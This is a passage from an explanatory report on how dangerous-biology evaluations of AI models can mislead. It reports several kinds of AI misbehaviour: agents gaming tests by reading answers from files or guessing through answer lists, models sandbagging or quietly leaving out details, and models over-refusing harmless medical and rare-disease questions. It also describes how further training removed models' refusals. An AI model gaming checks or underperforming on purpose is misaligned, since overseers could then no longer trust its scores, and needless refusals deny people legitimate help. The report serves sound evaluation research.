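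One agent had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's scripts, but it read the answer from accompanying text files instead. The documented cases come mainly from programming, cybersecurity, web research and scientific computing like this, and none involves a test of dangerous biology.

A milder case comes from *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026), which gave agents 97 long data-analysis tasks in ordinary biology, made up of 662 subtasks. In one version of the test, agents were told when an answer had failed and had up to three attempts. The researchers noticed that when a subtask had a fixed list of possible answers, agents tended to work through the list by guessing. With four options, three guesses would succeed 75% of the time.

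Shaked and Nagisetty call this observation anecdotal and don't say how often it happened. Their analysis of retries excluded the 177 subtasks with only fixed-choice answers, and scores on the other subtasks still rose with each attempt. They report an overall gain from feedback of 0.09 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this appears to include the fixed-choice subtasks, so some of it may come from guessing. Their agents had no network access, and 94 of the tasks are private, which makes it harder to look up answers.

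Other biology tests have scoring that an agent could exploit in principle. In ABLE, for example, AI models score protein designs, and an agent might arrive at a design that scores highly because of the models' errors.

A test can measure whether an agent relies on shortcuts by deliberately including one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a misleading shortcut in the data an agent can see, but not in the data held back for scoring. An agent that relies on the shortcut does well on the first set and badly on the second. The tasks involve machine learning, though biologists could build similar ones with laboratory data.

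Kirgis and colleagues accept that finding a shortcut shows some ability, but point out that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent would do elsewhere. Work with living cells involves no evaluation code to alter, so a score gained by altering it would overstate how well the agent can do the biology. The agent's resourcefulness may still be worrying for other reasons.

### What the logs can show

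Evaluators can't tell a shortcut from a real solution by the final score, but they can look for the difference in the log, the full record of what the agent received, did and produced. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined 3,810 runs that had received full credit. It counted an undeserved pass as cheating only if the log showed that the agent had knowingly chosen a specific way around the test, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. Evaluators measuring only what the agent can do should also discount accidental undeserved passes.

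Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide what they are looking for before they start, make sure the log is complete, and have people check a sample of the labels. They should then compare successful runs with failed ones. If agents tried to cheat only in runs that failed, the cheating did not inflate the score.

Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied a test in which agents act as airline customer-service staff, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Agents almost never passed a faulty task all five times, partly because the researchers began their search for faults with tasks that nearly every agent had failed.

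If half the tasks in a biosecurity test were impossible to pass, even a very dangerous model would score no more than 50%. Evaluators who set the danger threshold at 60% would then judge every model safe.

Reading thousands of logs takes a long time, so researchers often use another AI model to do it. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and the researchers disagreed with about a third of those. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other, with a separate team at Amazon reaching a different verdict on 9 of the 50 tasks. Logs from a biology test may also contain dangerous instructions, so Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and restricting who can read the logs.

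### Errors in grading

Sometimes the grader marks a correct answer wrong. A gene can have several names, for example, so a program that accepts only one will reject the others. Shaked and Nagisetty's graders look names up in a database to avoid this. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in a set of tasks called HCAST led to a 16% underestimate of one model's performance.

Open-ended answers are harder to grade. In the RAND report *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to write step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques. An AI grader scored the instructions with rubrics. In preliminary checks, the grader did about as well as human experts, but the researchers say a more rigorous study is needed to confirm this.

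They also say their rubrics need to handle clarity and the order of steps better. A rubric that only checks whether each step is present could give full marks to a procedure in the wrong order, which might be useless. Under such a rubric, a model could also get credit for identifying the cause of a failed experiment by listing every plausible one, though a beginner wouldn't know which to investigate first. The rubrics for World Class Biology reduce this risk by listing things an answer must not contain. A grader that gives marks for general quality might also favor a confident, well-written answer over a correct one.

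Even a grader that usually agrees with experts can distort scores. Suppose it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A model that is right 50% of the time still scores 50%, but one that is right 20% of the time scores 26%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. These errors pull scores toward 50%, so weak models look stronger than they are and strong models look weaker. Evaluators won't notice this distortion if they check the grader only on answers from models that are right about half the time.

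### When developers want a low score

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. On most benchmarks, developers aim for a high score because they use it to advertise their models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 programming tasks from a known benchmark with altered versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% on the original tasks to 68% on the altered ones, which suggests that some of its skill was specific to the originals.

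Ho and Berg pointed out that developers have the opposite incentive on a test of dangerous biology. Suppose a rule requires costly safeguards for any model that scores above 60%, and a new model scores 65%. If its developer removes hazardous knowledge from the model, the score and the danger both fall, which is the rule's purpose. If the developer instead lowers performance on the test alone, the score falls but the model is just as dangerous. A regulator who sees only the new score can't tell which the developer did.

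SecureBio warns that a company might suppress its model's scores on biology tests, but it bases this warning on incentives and doesn't name a company that has done so. Evidence that developers inflate programming scores doesn't show that they suppress biology scores, although both would be responses to the same kind of pressure. A model might also underperform on purpose without its developer's involvement.

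A score can mislead even when everyone acts in good faith. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter with keywords from papers that WMDP's makers had collected, and then used WMDP to test it. The filter may therefore have removed more of the knowledge that WMDP tests than of other dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could also still answer hard biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

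A low WMDP score therefore doesn't show that such a model would be useless to someone who gives it the right documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the documents could use them without the model. This reply is less reassuring if the person can't understand the documents.

Developers have less reason to suppress scores on tests that their customers care about. A poor result on LAB-Bench, which tests research-assistant tasks, could lose a company sales. Private tests also help, because it is hard to tune a model to questions the developer has never seen. But developers that run a test themselves still decide how hard to try for a good score.

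## Underelicitation: when a test draws out less than the model can do

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and report very different scores. One might let the model search the web and reason at length, and report 60%, while the other asks for an immediate answer and reports 40%. Both may have marked the answers correctly, but the second evaluator has underelicited the model.

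### Why a score is a lower bound

A model's score depends on the elicitation method. Assessing the worst case requires knowing the highest score the model could reach under any method a user might try, but evaluators have time for only a few. The best score they find is therefore a lower bound on the model's capability. Trying another method may raise this bound but can't lower it.

The argument assumes that nothing has inflated the score, but leaked answers or luck can inflate it. An evaluator who tries 20 equally good prompts on a 100-question test and reports the best result will probably report a score that is a few points too high by chance. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring the score on another.

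Underelicitation mostly causes trouble when a score is low. A model that scores above a danger threshold in a careless test would probably score even higher in a more careful one. A score below the threshold is harder to interpret, and SecureBio concludes that a finding that rules out dangerous capability deserves only as much confidence as the elicitation behind it.

### Prompts and reasoning time

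The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Evaluators can describe the task more fully, add solved examples or supply background information, but more detail isn't always better. When Lee and colleagues gave their agents extra biological information, it generally helped with redesigning a harmless fluorescent protein but not with a similar task on a viral protein. They conclude that even people with deep biological knowledge may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs. Evaluators therefore have to try several prompts.

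An agent may also receive conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the model's provider and the scaffold, which is the software that runs the model in a loop and connects it to tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which instructions about when to abstain from answering conflicted with the scaffold's prompts and reduced accuracy.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the user can often choose how much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores at three levels of reasoning effort for two models whose weights the company published. These are the results for the larger model.

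| Test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | High effort with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| HealthBench (conversations about health) | 53.0% | 55.9% | 57.6% | Not given |

High effort nearly tripled the HLE score but added less than five points on HealthBench. It sometimes lowered the smaller model's scores, as on a test of airline customer service, where the model scored 42.6% at medium effort and 38.0% at high effort. None of these tests measures dangerous biology. OpenAI used the highest setting when it tested how dangerous the larger model could become, so those results don't show how much a lower setting would have understated its capability.

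A test can also understate what an agent can do by giving it too few tokens, or pieces of text, to work with. In cybersecurity tests that Kirgis and colleagues cite, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens used, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. Under that pattern, a model that scored 20% with 100,000 tokens and 30% with a million would score about 40% with ten million. Testing at a single token budget therefore doesn't show the highest score a model can reach.

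### Repeated attempts

A model may fail a task once and solve it the next time. If it succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts.

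This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. If a model fails because it doesn't know a particular fact, it may fail in the same way every time. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, allows for this by raising the number of attempts, *k*, to a power α. With a 10% success rate and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 65% if α is 1, meaning the attempts are independent, about 28% if α is 0.5, and still 10% if α is 0.

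Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that OpenAI's model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching for flaws in publicly available code, where failures have few consequences, but failed attempts in a biology laboratory can use up weeks of work and scarce materials.

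Repeated attempts also help only a user who can recognize the right answer. Suppose a model produces ten plans for fixing a failed experiment and only one would work. A novice who can't judge them has to pick at random, with a 10% chance of success, the same as with a single attempt. An expert who can rule out eight of the bad plans has a 50% chance.

Success is easy to recognize in some tasks. If a script for a laboratory robot contains an invalid command, the software returns an error. Advice about why cells keep dying gives no such signal until someone tries it.

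When nobody can check the answers, evaluators sometimes run a model many times and take its most common answer. This didn't improve the score when Wallace and colleagues tried it on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. This may be because voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote among five independent attempts is right about 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, the average score is 50% with or without voting.

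Ruling out a capability also requires enough attempts. Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times on each ABC-Bench task, enough to roughly estimate an average. But a model that fails all ten times may still have a substantial true success rate. A model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. Evaluators would need 29 failures in a row to rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence.

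### Search, code and biology software

An agent can fail simply because it lacks a tool or can't get one to work. Kirgis and colleagues report that tool errors caused half or more of the failures in some tests, and that supplying missing tools often improved performance by more than 10%. These figures come from agent tests in general. The gain from tools also varies with the questions. OpenAI's model gained four points on HLE but less than one on GPQA Diamond.

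An agent given a tool may not use it well. On the ABC-Bench robot task, the model did better in the laboratory, with a person returning error messages, than when it had to check its own code in a simulator. Most errors in the laboratory involved wrong equipment names or wrong commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the message once. A person with a robot would see those messages too, so evaluators could come closer to real use by running the simulator automatically and returning its errors to the agent.

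A general language model may be poor at designing proteins by itself but able to operate specialized biology software that is good at it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* warns that the combination may have capabilities that don't show up when either is tested alone, and recommends testing them together. Evaluators who test the model without the software will underestimate what a user with both could do.

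It is hard to say how large this effect is. Lee and colleagues measured whether agents could operate two such programs, not how much the programs add to what an agent can accomplish. A better scaffold might have prevented some of their agents' mistakes with data, so even a test that includes the right software can underelicit an agent.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Unlike prompts and tools, further training changes the model itself. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can further train a model whose weights are public, so a developer that plans to publish weights needs to know what the model could do after others have trained it.

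Wallace and colleagues studied this question before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this adversary, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing dangerous requests, and then to do better at biology and at using a web browser. OpenAI did not release the resulting model.

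The researchers used four main biology tests. The first had long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and the second had multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The third was a version of ProtocolQA with short written answers instead of multiple choice. For the fourth, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used and that nobody could find online, then wrote questions about realistic mistakes in carrying them out.

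| Test | Human comparison | Result after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | About 20% for experts | Above the experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 42% for the median expert | Below the median expert |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below that expert |

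The gain over the released model was largest on the long-form questions, where that model scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to web browsing. On ProtocolQA, the retrained model still fell short of the experts, even though the researchers had included training material aimed at that weakness.

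They also compared the further-trained model with OpenAI's o3, an earlier model whose weights OpenAI had not released and which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level for biology. That level is for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The further-trained model scored about the same as o3 on the tacit knowledge test and worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, including the HPCT, the MBCT and a text-only part of the VCT, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the further-trained model had not reached the High level.

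The model generally did a little better than other companies' open-weight models, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers gave their own model further training and a browser, while most of the rival models had neither. With equal effort, the rivals would probably have scored higher. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that releasing the model added little to what was already available, but it also means the study underestimated how capable the existing models were. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

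Even a study with this budget gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the model's original training data. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the methods, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. Some of the changes, such as better scaffolds and more training material on faulty protocols, strengthened the elicitation.

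OpenAI had also roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in the model's original training data. To see whether this had weakened the model, the researchers trained it and OpenAI's o4-mini, whose data had no such reduction, to stop refusing, and then compared them. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests. This isn't very surprising, since scientific facts tend to appear in many documents and a model can learn them from the half that remains.

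### Biology models with hazardous data left out

Some developers leave an entire category of data out of training. Evo 2 is a biological foundation model, which learns patterns from biological data such as DNA much as a language model learns from text. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Evo 2 did badly at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses, which people took as evidence that it knew little about them.

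Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined whether that low score would persist if someone trained the model further. They built a set of tests called BioRiskEval, one of which measures perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a sequence.

After less than an hour of further training on some viruses, using one high-end chip, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of closely related viruses about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Training helped less with more distantly related viruses. In one family, much longer training lowered perplexity by about 20%, but perplexity remained above the level for harmless DNA. In another family, the longer training made no significant difference.

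Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations, a different task from predicting sequences. They compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation on which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Further training raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. But 0.164 is weak, and accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings.

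Evo 2 may already have contained some of the relevant information. Without training it further, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to its internal activity, using a small set of measured mutations, and got a correlation of 0.159. They take this as a sign that excluding the data did not keep the knowledge out. But the same procedure reached about 0.10 with a general language model not trained on DNA sequences, so much of the result may come from the measurements used to fit the statistical model.

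A gain on one of these measures didn't guarantee a gain on the others. On a test of predicting how harmful influenza strains are in mice, further training improved the best result by only 5%, although perplexity had dropped sharply. A developer who measured only perplexity would overestimate how much ability the training had restored. Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's abilities remain limited and that nobody could readily use them for harm. They also note that excluding data from training has sometimes held up well in language models, even after attempts to train the knowledge back in.

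Less skilled people may soon be able to do this kind of training. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, April 2026) describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to repeat an earlier study of further training on Evo 2. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. Median perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44 on the viruses used for training and from 3.60 to 3.09 on a smaller set held back for testing. The second drop was not statistically significant. The model was still improving when training stopped.

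The experiment had no comparison group, and Lukosiute and the agent could use published code that the earlier researchers didn't have. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the time saved was due to the agent. Righetti and colleagues judge the present risk to be low, partly because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks. They are more concerned that safeguards which depend on further training being difficult will weaken as coding agents improve. Testing only the model about to be released would miss this, so a developer that plans to publish the weights also needs to test the model after further training.

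### How much effort is enough

Evaluators can always try another prompt or spend more on computing, so they need a way to decide when to stop. Institutions are still working on standards. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments in test design. The group of evaluators convened by NTI (2026) plans to study how elicitation and scaffolds affect measured performance in biology.

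One sensible approach is to test the model with the resources available to the person evaluators are worried about. A novice using a company's chatbot can rephrase questions, ask again and use the search and coding tools the company provides, but usually can't retrain the model. A test with those tools and a generous number of attempts could be a fair match. A well-funded team using a model whose weights are public could also connect specialized software and train the model further, so evaluators would learn little about what that team could do from a test of prompts alone.

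Matching resources at release may not be enough, because people keep finding better ways to use a model afterward. A company that runs the model on its own servers can test it again later and add safeguards. It can't do this for copies of published weights, so it has a reason to test more thoroughly before publishing them.

Evaluators can also check whether the score keeps rising as they put in more effort. If doubling the reasoning budget no longer raises it, a larger budget would probably add little, but other changes might still help. OpenAI's researchers gained nothing from taking the most common of many answers, but web browsing helped considerably. Evaluators can use the logs to decide what to try next. If most failed runs end with a broken tool or a time limit, the test hasn't yet measured the model's ability in biology.

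Evaluators can use a safety margin to allow for the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a company would want safeguards on any model capable of scoring 60% on a test, and better elicitation has added up to 15 points on similar tests. It could then add the safeguards once a model scores 45%. Choosing the margin is difficult because the same increase in reasoning effort added 13 points on GPQA Diamond and fewer than five on HealthBench. A margin based on one test may be much too small for another, and a very large one would put safeguards on many harmless models.

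Readers need to know how evaluators set up a test. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the meaning of a result depends on design choices that evaluators often leave implicit or document poorly, including how they define, run and score the test. For example, "the agent failed" could mean that it failed in one attempt with a ten-minute limit, or in a hundred attempts with specialized software and expert help. The second failure is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

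Maximal elicitation can also overstate what a novice would get from a model. Few people have OpenAI's training infrastructure, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. Novices may also get less from a model than it can produce by itself. A score from a heavily trained research version is therefore a poor estimate of how much help an ordinary user gets today.

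But novices don't have to do all the work themselves. One skilled person can modify an open-weight model and share it publicly, and Wallace and colleagues point out that many such models already have public versions that no longer refuse. The Evo 2 experiment suggests that coding agents may also take over some of the technical work. A score under maximal elicitation is therefore useful for ruling out dangerous capability, because a model that fails even with expert help is unlikely to do better for a novice. If the model passes, evaluators still need to find out how much of that performance a novice could get.

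Evaluators could report two scores, one from a setup an ordinary user might have and one from the strongest elicitation they could manage. If the scores were 30% and 70%, most of the danger would depend on skilled users or on someone making the better setup easy to use. If they were 65% and 70%, restricting access to advanced tools would do little to reduce the danger.

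## Refusals that look like inability

Good prompts and tools can't show what a model knows if it won't answer. Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, and many add a content filter, a separate system that blocks a request before the model sees it or an answer before the user does. Questions about dangerous biology trigger both refusals and filters. If the scorer marks every unanswered question wrong, a knowledgeable model with strong safeguards can get the same score as one that knows little biology.

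Refusals can look like inability even on ordinary medical questions, as Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 79.7%, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 scored between 94% and 96%. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions and got 96.6% of the rest right.

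Evaluators can usually count refusals, because the model explicitly declines to help or the filter returns an error. Sandbagging can look the same as ignorance, because in both cases the model attempts an answer and gets it wrong.

Some refusals are harder to see. When SecureBio's biologists talked with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, the model often moved the conversation to general concepts and left out practical details. On a test scored with a rubric, such an answer would lose marks for the omissions, and the scorer might not record a refusal. To look for such cases, Anthropic had another model read 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and grade them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to Anthropic's description quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

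### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

From April 2 to April 9, 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions of the model). The biology content filter was off, so any refusals came from the model itself. SecureBio tested the later checkpoint on its question sets and reported refusals separately from wrong answers. The checkpoint refused no questions on the VCT, and on the other three sets it refused far fewer than some earlier models had.

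| Test | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| MBCT (molecular biology) | None refused | Claude Opus 4: over half |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 0.1% refused | Claude Opus 4: over 90%; GPT-5.4: 35% |
| World Class Biology | 4.9% refused | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4: about 16% each |

SecureBio says that on a separate test of refusals, GPT-5.4's results included blocks by its filter, while the new checkpoint had no filter. The same difference may explain much of the gap on the HPCT, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 more willing to help than GPT-5.4.

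The checkpoint answered almost every HPCT question, so its score is easy to interpret. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but Opus 4 answered less than a tenth of the test.

### Three ways to score a refusal

Evaluators can score a refusal as a wrong answer, exclude it, or count it as a success. Excluding refusals gives a refusal-corrected score, which is accuracy on only the questions the model didn't refuse. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right, the three methods give scores of (1 − *r*) × *a*, *a*, and (1 − *r*) × *a* + *r*.

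| Refused | Right on the rest | Refusal as zero | Refusal-corrected | Refusal as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 70% | 45.5% | 70% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 70% | 7% | 70% | 97% |

The true score, which the model would get if it tried every question, lies somewhere between the first and third figures. That range is as wide as the share of questions refused. With 35% refused, the true score is between 45.5% and 80.5%. With 90% refused, it is between 7% and 97%.

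Scoring refusals as zero makes sense for some purposes. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this so that every model's score covers the same questions. The resulting score also roughly reflects what an ordinary user would get from a model with its safeguards on, but it can greatly understate what the model can do.

The refusal-corrected score is 70% in both rows of the table, so it doesn't show how much of the test the model refused. It is also noisy when few answers remain. If a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right, the standard error on its 70% is about 14 percentage points. SecureBio fades the points on its charts for models that refused more than a quarter of a test. Liu and colleagues put asterisks beside ABC-Bench scores when a model refused at least half of the attempts.

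Even modest refusal rates can change a ranking. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.4's refusal-corrected score was 57.2%, ahead of the new checkpoint's 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, so its true score could be from 48% to 64%. If the checkpoint's score also excludes refusals, its range is about 51% to 55%. GPT-5.4 may well know more of this material, but these scores are not enough to establish that.

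OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its tests, according to a passage quoted in a LessWrong post, *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. OpenAI describes the result as a conservative upper bound. If that figure is below the danger threshold, the model would also have scored below the threshold without refusing. But a model that refuses more gets a higher score. The LessWrong post suggests that the few large jumps in Astra's results are probably artifacts of this rule.

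OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 48.4% before the adjustment and 63.5% after it on TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about unpublished protocols. If refusals earned no credit in the first figure, Astra refused about 15% of the questions, and its score with refusals excluded would be about 57%. All three scores exceed OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%. If the threshold were 60%, only the adjusted score would exceed it.

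The same card calls this kind of figure "refusal-adjusted" and reports SecureBio's scores as "refusal-corrected". SecureBio's scores leave out refusals, unlike the "refusal-adjusted" figures, and readers could easily confuse the two.

### Which questions go missing

A refusal-corrected score would estimate the true score well if the model refused questions at random. But on a test of dangerous biology, it probably refuses the most hazardous questions, which are the ones evaluators most want answered. The few HPCT questions that Claude Opus 4 answered were probably the ones that sounded least dangerous.

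Correcting for refusals by scoring only the questions a model answers can overstate or understate its ability. Suppose half the questions on a test are routine and half are hazardous, and a model refuses all the hazardous ones. If it would get 80% of the routine questions right but only 40% of the hazardous ones, perhaps because its developer removed hazardous material from the training data, its refusal-corrected score is 80% and its true score is 60%. If it would get 60% of the routine questions and 80% of the hazardous ones right, its refusal-corrected score is 60% and its true score is 70%.

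Models and filters also refuse many harmless questions. On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 refused came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. The refused questions weren't especially hard. Based on the published counts, at least 179 of the 222 refused questions were ones that all three other models got right.

Okonkwo and colleagues compared Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on the whole test, so some of its lead might come from having skipped questions. Comparing the models only on questions they all answered would remove that source of unfairness, but it would not measure performance on the questions that at least one model refused.

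The most extreme result came from RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases and gave only six usable answers. Its published score for naming the right disease first is 0.36%, or four of the 1,122 cases. Counting only the six usable answers, the score would be 67%. When the researchers retried the refused cases with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 of them and named the right disease first in 39.4%. The other models scored 21% to 28% on the full set. The 104 cases were not a random sample, so Fable 5's accuracy on the rest is unknown.

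### Refusals that contain part of the answer

Models often submit an answer even when they refuse, but all three scoring rules treat a refusal as an empty answer. On the ABC-Bench task about getting around DNA suppliers' checks, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint partly or completely refused 23% of attempts. SecureBio found that in those attempts, the model typically submitted a partially correct answer anyway.

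The same thing happened on ABLE, which tests how well models operate AI tools for protein design. In some runs the model said it couldn't help, suggested a safer alternative, and then did work on that alternative which also met some of the original requirements. In other runs it refused but kept using the software, sometimes until it had finished the task.

The averages show that runs with these refusals earned some credit. If a model refuses in 80% of its runs and those runs score zero, its average can't be higher than 20%. But on several ABLE tasks, the checkpoint's average score was higher than the share of runs without a refusal. On the planning task, the average was above zero even though every run contained a refusal.

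SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores for ABLE leave out every run with a refusal, even when the model went on to do the work. This discards evidence of ability and leaves no runs to score for the planning task. When refusals are this common, evaluators learn more by recording both whether the model refused and how much of the task it completed in each run. A run with a refusal and a half-finished task is evidence that the model has some ability and that its safeguard is unreliable.

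*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to help with protein-design problems involving targets at three levels of risk. At the riskiest level, nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help, which a yes-or-no count of refusals would miss.

How evaluators detect refusals therefore affects the score. Okonkwo and colleagues looked for error codes and set phrases, a method that would count "I can't help with that" as a refusal whatever came next. Liu and colleagues also had an AI model read the transcripts, and counted a partial answer as a refusal if the agent gave safety as the reason.

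### Versions without refusals

Turning off the content filter doesn't remove the model's learned tendency to refuse. To remove that as well, developers make "helpful-only" versions, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree".

Refusals can make a very large difference to a score. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to release refused the DNA-screening task outright. The railfree version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. If the refusal were scored as zero, someone who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that the underlying model could not do the task.

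The extra training used to make a helpful-only version may change more than the model's willingness to answer. OpenAI tested both versions of Astra on several prediction tasks with unpublished laboratory data. The helpful-only version did worse at predicting how mutations affect a human protein (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly better at predicting whether coronaviruses can enter cells (0.45 against 0.42). These differences may be due to chance, or the training may have weakened some of the model's abilities. OpenAI reports the better result for the protein task, which is sensible when the aim is to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

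Removing refusals doesn't guarantee that the model will perform as well as it can. It might still sandbag, or habitually leave out details without any indication. Outside researchers often can't check for this because they have access only to the public version of the model.

Developers sometimes release more than one version of a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A low biology score for Fable 5 is therefore weak evidence of what those partners could do with Mythos 5.

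### Benchmarks that test refusal itself

Some benchmarks are designed to measure refusals, and their scores are easy to mistake for measures of capability. For example, SecureBio developed BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts written by experts. According to Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a model should refuse 398 of these prompts for general users and answer the other 144. They say such tests measure whether a model responds, not what it is capable of.

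On BioTIER, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, while SecureBio says the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the scoring that counts any response addressing the request as an answer, even if it is incomplete or wrong. Under that scoring, a model that gave confident but nonsensical answers to every prompt would appear unsafe, though it would be little use to an attacker.

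*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer tasks, with 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data. The 16 tested combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all refused the routine ones more often. The researchers think the filters were reacting more to words such as "pathogen" than to the hazard.

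Most of these refusals came from the filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%, or about 7% of the tasks the filter let through.

The red-team tasks partly depend on capability, because an agent has to analyze a DNA sequence or a protein structure to see the danger. An agent that accepts a task may be willing to help with something dangerous, or it may not have noticed the danger. Wintermute and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by asking agents whether they should accept a task, instead of asking them to do it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% before. The improvement was small, and few runs were left to measure it because the filters had blocked so many.

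## Sandbagging: evidence that models underperform on purpose

Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model gives wrong answers to evaluation questions it could answer correctly, either deliberately or because its developer arranged it.

Sandbagging can happen in three ways, and each needs different evidence. First, a developer might train or configure a model to do badly on a particular test, perhaps to avoid burdensome safeguards. To show this, an investigator would need evidence about the developer as well as the model, such as training records or another version of the model that scores much higher.

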